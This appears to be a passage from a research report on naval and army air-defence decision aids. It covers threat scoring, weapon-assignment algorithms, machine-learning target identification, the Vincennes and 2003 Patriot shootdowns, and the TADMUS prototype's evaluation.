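| 0% | 14.90 | 0.27 |

An aid that treats identity as settled uses only the first row. Once an operator or a rule has labelled B hostile, the aid recommends firing at it, whether the evidence makes that label 95% or 60% likely to be correct. At 60%, the expected loss from firing is nearly three times that from leaving B alone. If B is in fact friendly, even an aid with a perfect optimiser will recommend firing, because the optimiser cannot detect that the label is wrong.

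A threat score can hide the same problem. An aircraft that is certainly hostile and would do 4 units of damage has an expected damage of 4. So does an aircraft that is only 10% likely to be hostile but would do 40 units of damage if it were. If the aid uses expected damage as the value of a threat, both aircraft get the same value, even though there is a 90% chance that the second is not hostile. Designers need to keep the probability that a track is hostile separate from the damage it could do, and have the aid use both when it assigns weapons.

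An aid that did this could show the tactical action officer that firing at B requires more than 87% certainty. This would direct attention to how sure the crew is, which they can still improve by radio or by sending a fighter to look. It would help only if the aid's estimate of p were sound, and a faulty IFF set can make that estimate badly wrong, as may have happened aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024.

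### Searching for the best plan

With two threats and identical interceptors, a computer can check every plan, or it can assign each interceptor in turn to the threat where it saves the most. Each further shot at a threat saves less than the one before, so this shot-by-shot method always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical, but it may not when they differ. Naeem and colleagues complained in 2009 that most semi-automated systems still used a "greedy" method, working through the targets one at a time and assigning the best available weapon to each.

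Suppose threat A is worth 10 and threat B is worth 8, and two ships have one interceptor each. The first ship has a 0.8 chance of hitting A and a 0.7 chance of hitting B. The second has a 0.7 chance of hitting A but, because of its position, only a 0.1 chance of hitting B. A greedy aid assigns the first ship to A, then the second to B, for an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.9, or 9.2. Swapping the ships reduces the loss to 5.4. The greedy aid misses this assignment because it gives A the best weapon before evaluating the options for B, and the swap requires giving A its second-best weapon.

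Checking every plan soon becomes impossible. If 20 different weapons can each engage any of 20 threats, there are 20 to the power of 20 plans, or about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than three billion years. Cleverer methods can rule out most plans without examining them, but weapon assignment is NP-complete, as *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) recounts, and no known method is fast on every large example of such a problem. Researchers therefore turned to heuristics, which find a good plan quickly without proving that it is the best.

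This argument for approximation has weakened. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal ones for 200 of each within seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, report handling 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop, and finding exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours. Norkin replaces the curves in the formula with short straight lines, which standard software can handle, and can make the approximation as close as needed. A ship will never face 10,000 missiles at once, so solving the assignment problem for a single volley is no longer the obstacle.

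Battles that last several rounds are harder to plan. If there is time, the ship can fire one interceptor at A and one at B, see what happens, and then fire the third at A if it has survived, or otherwise at B. In the first example this reduces the expected loss from 2.1 to about 1.5. But the aid has to plan for every combination of survivors. With 20 threats there are about a million combinations, and some 20 million ways to divide ten identical interceptors among the threats in the opening round alone.

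In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how much is lost by using simple rules instead of the best possible policy. One rule spreads the interceptors evenly over the surviving threats and ignores how hard each is to hit. They proved that this rule is optimal when the threats are equally hard to hit, or when the defence can fire only two shots a round. When the number of shots per round keeps pace with the number of threats, the rule needs at most a fixed number of rounds more than the optimal policy to destroy them all, however large the attack. Rules that account for each threat's difficulty came close to the optimum in numerical tests, but the even spread remains a sensible choice when the crew don't know which threats are hard to hit.

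This makes it easier to build an aid that officers can understand, since an officer can learn the even-spread rule in one sentence. The model is simplified, however. It assumes that the defence learns for certain after each round which threats it has destroyed, that it must fire its full allowance of interceptors every round, and that every track is a threat. The model is therefore useful for deciding how to divide fire, but not whether to fire at B.

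### Where machine learning enters

Machine learning has most to offer in identification, because nobody has a formula for it. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system built to help fighter pilots tell eight types of aircraft and missile apart. Three learned models each use one second of data on a target's movement and radar reflection to estimate the probability of each type. Individually, the models are right 74% to 81% of the time. The system combines their estimates and carries the result forward to the next second, which raises accuracy to 88%.

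Its most useful feature is that it can give an uncertain answer. Bombers and airliners moved so similarly in the data that the models often confused them. When the evidence is split between the two, the system shifts its belief to "bomber or airliner" instead of picking one. Bhutia and colleagues argue that a pilot is better off with an uncertain answer than a wrong one. The threshold calculation above supports them, because an aid can apply the threshold only if it has an estimate of its own uncertainty. The feature also makes the results look better than they are. When Bhutia and colleagues score whole flights, they count "bomber or airliner" as correct for either, though a pilot deciding whether to shoot would learn very little from that answer.

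The training data are a bigger weakness. No public recordings of combat aircraft exist, so Bhutia and colleagues simulated 500 flights of each aircraft type, each lasting 20 seconds. Their simulated airliners and bombers both fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, well below an airliner's normal cruising speed of about 250. Some of the confusion between the two may come from the simulation. The system also receives only altitude out of the six cues that Navy crews relied on most. It has no information on IFF replies, flight origin or air routes.

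The system also predicts intent with 93% accuracy on simulated flights, but this measures agreement with rules that Bhutia and colleagues wrote themselves. It is not evidence that the software can tell what another pilot intends. One rule labels a fighter hostile if it is closing on the pilot's aircraft with its nose pointed towards it. That rule would also label a friendly fighter coming to join the formation as hostile, because the inputs do not show whose side an aircraft is on. The system coped well with moderate random noise in tests, but those tests do not cover deception, such as an enemy imitating an airliner, which Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge they did not model.

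The 88% is the share of all targets that the system gets right, while the 5/6 threshold, about 83%, applies to the chance that a particular track is hostile. An accuracy above 83% therefore doesn't show that the system's "hostile" labels are reliable enough to fire on. When nearly all the aircraft nearby are friendly, most of those labels can be false alarms even if the system is quite accurate, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

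Researchers have also used machine learning to score threats. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) address the difficulty of deciding how much each attribute of an enemy unit should count. They train a neural network to rate enemy units in game scenarios through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward it receives. Experts no longer have to set the weights by hand, but officers can no longer check those weights and notice, for example, that they undervalue a slow attack drone.

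Learned policies are attractive for weapon assignment because they are fast and flexible. Designers do most of the computing beforehand, by training the program on simulated attacks, so in battle it proposes a plan almost at once. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* goes further and uses a large language model to reassign interceptors as an engagement develops. It points to real difficulties that the basic formula leaves out, such as targets that manoeuvre unpredictably and the dependence of the best assignment on how each interceptor will steer. These are good reasons to try learning, but designers should show that a learned policy outperforms simple rules of the kind Chen and colleagues tested by enough to justify being harder to understand.

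Opacity is easier to manage in weapon assignment than in identification, because a second program can check a plan without knowing how the learned policy produced it. The program can use the formula to calculate the plan's expected loss and compare it with that of a simple rule's plan. If the learned plan is worse, the aid can discard it. An identity label can't be checked this way, because the program would need to know the true identity already.

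The check also won't catch a mistake that the policy and the formula share. In the example, the penalty for hitting a friend was 20, and an officer who thinks that is far too low can raise it and see the recommendation change. In a learned policy, the designers build that penalty into the reward before training, and changing it usually requires retraining. If every aircraft in the simulated attacks was hostile, the penalty was never applied during training.

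## USS Vincennes in 1988 and the decision aid built after it

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing on its assigned route to Dubai. Aegis recorded the climb correctly, but the crew told their captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Engineers at Dahlgren recovered from the ship's tapes the second-by-second data Aegis held on the aircraft and which buttons most of the operators pressed. They could not recover what the captain, the tactical action officer or the captain's air-defence adviser did at their consoles, so investigators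 had only testimony about those actions.

### Seven minutes

The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and the Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military aircraft and airliners, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Under a standing directive, crews labelled every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late.

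The table gives local time and distances in nautical miles. The altitudes come from the ship's tapes.

| Time | Distance | Altitude in Aegis | In the CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | He reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain's adviser reports an F-14 to the task force commander |
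| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | A petty officer starts calling out updates whenever the circuit is free |
| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 ft | He is reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The missiles hit |

The F-14 label began with one IFF reading. Both civilian and military aircraft answer challenges in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor saw Mode II, code 1100, on a separate IFF readout, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The reading never entered the Aegis track file, which held only the airliner's Mode III code, 6760, from take-off to impact. The readout picked up signals from a set distance that had to be moved by hand, and the supervisor had set it on Bandar Abbas.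 Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. A colleague challenged the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the label stayed, and an operator put it on the large screen.

The aircraft's track number also changed. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft over Link 11, a forerunner of Link 16, as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's system adopted that number. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number then got data on the wrong aircraft. The tapes show one operator doing so for five seconds at 10:22, when the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet and the airliner at about 9,000.

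The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer in the table. Three other watchstanders supported him, though perhaps not independently. Yet for three minutes, people in the same room had been broadcasting warnings to the aircraft that gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. One of them later remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, but Aegis had recorded it at 12,950 feet.

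The pilot answered none of the warnings. Some went out on a military distress frequency, and ships were briefed on arrival that airliners would not reply on it. The others went out on the civil distress frequency, but the investigation found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

Captain Will Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks in the CIC. An officer who had noticed the aircraft climbing told Rogers it was possibly commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. But the adviser Rogers trusted most on air defence told him it was an F-14 with a military IFF code that was ignoring warnings, descending and speeding up towards the ship. Rogers had held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because the ship detected no fighter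 radar. At 10:24:05, when the aircraft was inside the range of Iran's air-to-surface missiles, he turned the firing key.

The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. He also thought the F-14 label was not critical, because without it the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

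If Crowe is right, the standing directive did more harm than any misread number. Under it, the crew could treat the aircraft as an enemy unless they had proof that it wasn't, and in seven minutes no proof came. Crist ordered a correction to the directive, but by then the mistaken details had spread well beyond the ship. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

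### Stress and expectation

Fogarty could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story rejects data that do not fit it. Crist attributed the petty officer's reports to this, along with fatigue and tension.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. The supervisor who looked at the timetable saw no departure due at 10:17. But the timetable did list one airline departure from Bandar Abbas that morning, at 9:50, with the next at 12:40. Over the previous week, F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from the airport. An aircraft taking off within half an hour of the only scheduled flight was probably that flight running late, unless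 the gunfight had brought a fighter out.

The crew of USS Sides followed the same aircraft and heard the Vincennes call it an F-14, but some of them judged it to be a regular pilgrim flight. One of its officers watched the aircraft climb to 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. However, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. The comparison shows that a crew could read the data correctly, but it cannot separate the effect of stress from the effect of having less to do.

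Rogers's arrangement of the watch also made a mistake less likely to be caught. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him as an adviser, and an officer who had not finished qualifying took over as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator. The tapes show the new coordinator pressing buttons in the wrong order and repeatedly receiving a message to select a weapon. The adviser was also speaking on the radio to the task force commander. Crist wrote that if the adviser had glanced at the console in front of him, he would have seen the aircraft's altitude rising.

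### A number without a trend

To check an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to look at a small text panel, the character read-out, because the large screens could not show altitude in real time. The panel gave the current altitude as a number, so to see a trend, the operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that an engineer, Matt Jaffe, had pressed years before for an indicator of how fast a track's altitude was changing. Jaffe worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, the main contractor, after serving in Vietnam on ships with similar systems. He ended up screaming at his boss over the indicator, but RCA did not add one. Ding also raises a second possibility, that someone mistook the falling distance for a falling altitude, since both were numbers and the distance was dropping by about a mile every ten seconds.

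A trend indicator on the panel could have prevented the petty officer's error, if he was looking at the right track. It would not have helped the adviser, who passed on the report without looking at the panel, or Rogers, who was relying on what he heard. Crowe's suggestion to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen was a better remedy for them.

The change of track number could explain the reported descent more neatly. Ding cites a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway in which the crew asked about track 4474, believing it was still the Iranian aircraft, and got data on a Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Several details in the Department of Defense's investigation fit this account. The broadcaster who remembered 7,800 feet also remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the airliner was at 8,400 feet and the Navy aircraft was at or near 11,900. Two people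 remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots. The Navy aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the airliner never exceeded about 385.

However, the tapes record only that single five-second look at 4474, and the system dropped the track forty seconds later, before or at about the time the reports of a descent began. The petty officer who made most of those reports remembered noticing the change of number while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. Data from the captain's, adviser's and TAO's consoles are missing, so there may have been other mistaken look-ups. The mix-up probably distorted some of the crew's memories, and perhaps what they said at the time, but it is not a proven cause of the descent reports. Either way, as Ding argues, Aegis should have alerted operators when it renumbered a track.

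### How the software was developed

Ding traces the display to the way the Pentagon bought software. Aegis followed the "waterfall" model, in which the developer fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds and tests. RCA wrote a specification, and the Navy reviewed it in one meeting of a few hours, according to Jaffe. By the time sailors could try the system, changing its basic design was too expensive.

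The system's tests came late and were unrealistic. A General Accounting Office report, published three weeks after the shootdown, found that crews in the sea trials could work out roughly where and when a simulated attack would come. Crews that know an attack is coming don't practise deciding whether an aircraft is attacking at all. The report's evidence is valuable because it comes from interviews held before the shootdown, when no one knew how the system would fail.

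Jaffe's story does not fully fit Ding's theory that users' objections arrive too late to matter. Jaffe had used such systems in combat and objected during development, but his managers heard him and decided against him. If more sailors had been involved, they might have backed him up, but the immediate failure was the managers' judgement. This account also rests on one man's recollection several decades later. Ding's wider point still holds. The official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, so it could hardly have found a cause in RCA's offices.

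### Did the crew reject a correct answer?

Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of "a bias against the automation", or algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending from take-off, but that the crew did not recognise this.

The investigation found that Aegis held the correct altitude and IFF code but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. A Mode III reply did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had also used that mode. The track's labels were "assumed enemy", which came from the directive, and "F-14", which came from the crew. None of the system's alert rules tripped during the engagement.

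So the crew had no correct recommendation to reject. They overlooked or misread correct data, and they accepted one incorrect reading from another piece of equipment, the Mode II code. Accepting that reading looks more like over-reliance than aversion, although a person still had to attach it to the wrong aircraft. Training should teach crews when to trust an aid if they overrule its sound recommendations, but if they have no recommendation and cannot see what the data show, better displays are the first thing to try.

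### TADMUS and its prototype

After the Vincennes and Stark incidents, the Office of Naval Research started Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme that studied how stress affects decisions in air defence and what could reduce the harm (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris). Part of the programme built a prototype aid for the captain and tactical action officer of a single ship near a crowded coast. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the aid in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*.

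The researchers first watched experienced officers use ordinary displays in a simulator. The officers forgot track numbers or confused similar ones, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered climbing tracks as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first opinion of a contact throughout the scenario, despite later information. Investigators suspected much the same errors on the Vincennes. Because these officers made them without the danger of combat, the findings weaken any account of the shootdown that depends on one unusually frightened crew.

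The design drew on theories of "naturalistic" decision-making, which describe what experienced people do under pressure instead of what an ideal reasoner would do. In 87% of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation, they used feature matching, comparing a contact with ones they had met before. In another 12%, they used explanation-based reasoning, building a story to explain evidence that did not fit a familiar pattern. When choosing a response, they nearly always used recognition-primed decision-making, which means they recognised a situation for which they already had a planned tactic, and they seldom compared alternatives.

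| Display | What it showed | What it was meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Tracks coded by colour and shape, with air corridors and weapon ranges | A quick grasp of the whole situation |
| Priority strip | A button for each of the most urgent tracks, in order | Attention, so that officers did not fix on one contact |
| Track profile | A side view of a track's altitude and distance over time | Feature matching |
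| Response manager | Planned actions on a timeline, with those already taken | Recognition-primed decisions |
| Track summary | Current data in text, with an arrow for the altitude trend | Closer study of a track, for explanation-based reasoning |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an identity, and the assumptions behind it | Explanation-based reasoning |

The side view and the arrow both showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes crew got wrong. An officer who selected a track would see its whole path replayed, with a climbing airliner appearing as a rising line, so he would not have to remember its altitude from a minute earlier.

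### Evidence instead of a verdict

The last display in the table let an officer choose "threat", "non-threat" or "unknown" for a track and see which data supported that assessment, which contradicted it, what was missing, and what he would have to assume to accept it. Morrison and colleagues wanted the prototype to "support rather than aid (automate) decision making". They reasoned that an officer who has settled on an explanation tends to look for confirmation, so the display should show him the contrary evidence. Liebhaber and Feher later found that sailors explained away about a third of the cues that did not fit, which suggests that the display addressed a real problem.

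The list of assumptions also showed the officer what to check, which a label of "hostile, 80%" alone does not. If he could call an aircraft a threat only by assuming that it carried a weapon, he might send a friendly aircraft to look.

If Rogers's adviser had selected "threat" for track 4131, the display might have listed the take-off from a military airfield, the course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings as supporting evidence. The contrary evidence might have included the steady climb, the position inside an air corridor and the lack of fighter radar emissions. If the display drew on the Aegis track file, it would have shown only the airliner's IFF code, and the adviser could have asked where the Mode II report had come from. He might not have read such a list, though, with an aircraft closing at six miles a minute.

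The prototype did calculate a threat assessment and a priority for each track, and its evidence display showed the data behind them. Officers who tried it asked to be able to override both the assessment and the priority. The principle was that the software could reach a conclusion but had to show the case against it. A modern learned model that outputs only a label could not easily do this, because it has no list of reasons to display.

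### Thirty-two runs in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a CIC simulator in San Diego. The experiment focused on each team's captain and TAO, 16 people in all. The paper calls them experts but does not give their ranks. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many contacts in a short time, several of which had unclear intentions. The teams had only the simulator's ordinary displays in two scenarios, and had the prototype as well in the other two. The researchers varied the order between teams so that practice would not favour one condition. Everyone had training on both systems and two practice runs.

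The version tested had no map of its own. It had a display that used coloured squares to compare a track with standard patterns. The officers disliked this display, and the researchers later dropped it.

To measure awareness, the researchers paused at set moments, asked each team which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario the difference was not significant, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Earlier recognition is still useful because it gives a crew time to make a radio call or have a fighter identify the contact.

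The results were mixed when experts scored whether teams took the actions the rules of engagement required. Teams with the prototype were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The researchers had also predicted that these teams would wait longer before taking provocative steps, such as issuing warnings or illuminating an aircraft with fire-control radar, but they found no difference. They then suggested that warnings might be a poor measure, because a captain with a good picture of the situation could reasonably decide not to warn. That may be true, but an explanation like this could have fit almost any result. The experiment does not show that the prototype reduced premature action.

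Teams talked less when they had the prototype. They exchanged significantly less sensor data by voice, presumably because they could read it themselves. About a fifth of all messages were requests for clarification or replies to them, and with the prototype fewer of these concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals or the identity of tracks. Questions about ambiguous orders rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers thought that officers had become more precise about which track they meant and so queried vague orders more often. The share of talk devoted to critical contacts hardly changed.

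Observers checked once a minute and found the captains and TAOs attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. The officers looked mainly at the summary, the side view and the response timeline. They rated the prototype's overall usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and thought the evidence display would help substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

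### What eight teams can show

Those ratings are the only evidence on the question that led to the programme. Morrison and colleagues report no count of wrongful engagements, and a count would mean little because the teams completed only 16 runs with the prototype. If crews wrongly fired in one run out of 100, there would be an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of seeing no such error in 16 runs. Even if no errors occurred, the true error rate could be as high as about 17% per run, at the 95% confidence level.

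The study is better suited to frequent behaviour, such as how often people ask for an altitude, but even there the statistics are fragile. The test for exchanges of sensor data gave a t value of 2.16, just above the significance threshold of 2.13 for 15 degrees of freedom. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 paired observations, but these came from only eight teams, and two results from the same team are not independent. With eight independent pairs, the threshold would be 2.36.

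The experiment also compared the old displays alone with the old displays plus several new ones. Morrison and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test each display separately. The gains might have come from the side view alone, with the evidence list adding little. The paper reports no runs in which the prototype received false data. The experiment therefore shows that presenting good data more clearly probably helps experienced officers notice important contacts sooner, but not how they would behave if the evidence list itself contained a mistake like the Mode II reading.

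### After the trials

The researchers used the results to build a second version, which had its own map and left out the coloured squares. This process was nearly the opposite of the one Ding describes for Aegis. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) lists the extensive involvement of experts in the field as one of the design's three foundations, along with the study of how officers think and rules for compensating for the limits of memory and attention. Some of the officers' requests also showed the researchers how officers made decisions. For example, officers wanted to see several tracks together because they judged each contact partly by what the others were doing.

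Work on the prototype continued for at least two more years. Schmorrow (1998) wrote a usability thesis on it, *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, outlines plans for the programme's last phase, which would combine the aid with team training and produce guidelines for using them together. The programme also produced a self-paced trainer for crews at sea. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this partly to smaller budgets, smaller crews and more operations overseas. A trainer is easier to introduce than a new display because it doesn't require changing the ship's combat system.

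None of this work records the complete prototype entering service. One of its aims was to put what an officer needs on a single integrated display. That aim was still unmet in 2019, when Iversen and DiVita described TAOs piecing the picture together from separate systems.

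## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews acted on wrong identifications from their system, whereas the crew of USS Vincennes had misread data that Aegis recorded correctly. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

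Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it reported a ballistic missile near the F/A-18 when there was none. Neither crew thought it was shooting at an aircraft.

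### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. The pilot began his descent at just under 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They challenged the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. These details come from *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

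The board found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base fit them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew challenged the track and got no reply, this could look like independent confirmation that it was a missile, but the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify it as one.

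The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

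The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

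The crew might also have saved the Tornado by waiting. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not covered false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, another crew following the same rules could have made the same mistake.

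Published accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but do not specify which ones.

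### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery could fire. Hawley recounts that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying tracks, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on Central Command's findings. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

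The tactical director at battalion level then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own radar to find its target in the last part of its flight. Its radar detected White's jet while searching for a ballistic missile.

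If interference between neighbouring radars caused the missile track, both batteries could have picked up the same false track, so the second battery's report would have added little evidence that the missile was real.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. In his account, nobody knowingly approved a shot, but according to a 2019 CNA study cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

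The remedy depends on which account is right. Crews need practice in questioning tracks if an operator approved too readily, but they need better controls if an officer did not realise that his order would fire a missile. One such control would be a warning on the screen that any launcher returned to ready will fire at once. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, but he was not in the command post and published it 14 years afterwards.

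### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot's nine engagements of enemy missiles took place amid some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. When real targets are this rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, which statisticians call a base-rate problem.

Suppose the software catches every real attack and misreads one friendly sortie in 1,000 as an attack. It would raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. Although it would classify 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly, only 18% of its alarms would be real. The next table shows how this share changes with the error rate.

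| Friendly sorties misread | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 96% |

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which matches the row with two false alarms. The number of false alarms was probably higher, since crews may have dismissed some. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough for pilots to fear flying near the batteries. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, batteries also held their fire against six more real missiles because of where those were going to land. Counting those six as true alarms would raise the 18% to 27%.

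The calculation also treats each sortie as one chance for error. Many flights never came near a battery, but others passed several, and each radar observed them repeatedly. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were four million, an error rate of one in a million would still produce four false alarms.

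The two kinds of alarm also had very different records. Nine ballistic missile engagements were against real missiles and one was against a ghost track. According to a British press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so any alarm for one was false, however good the software was. The crew who shot down the Tornado on the third night could not have known that Iraq would fire none, but training could have taught them which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and how likely it was to use them. The RAF board found that their training had not covered threats specific to Iraq.

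Crews could not have learned this from experience either, because with 50 alarms spread over 60 fire units, most would see one or none in the month. An operator who has never seen a false alarm will probably treat the first one as real, unless someone has told him how likely alarms are to be false.

An independent check can remove most false alarms. If battalion headquarters recognised nine out of ten misread friendly aircraft and never mistook an enemy missile for a friend, the 41 false alarms would fall to about four, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from 18% to 69%. The Tornado's battery lost roughly this kind of check when its communications equipment failed to arrive in time.

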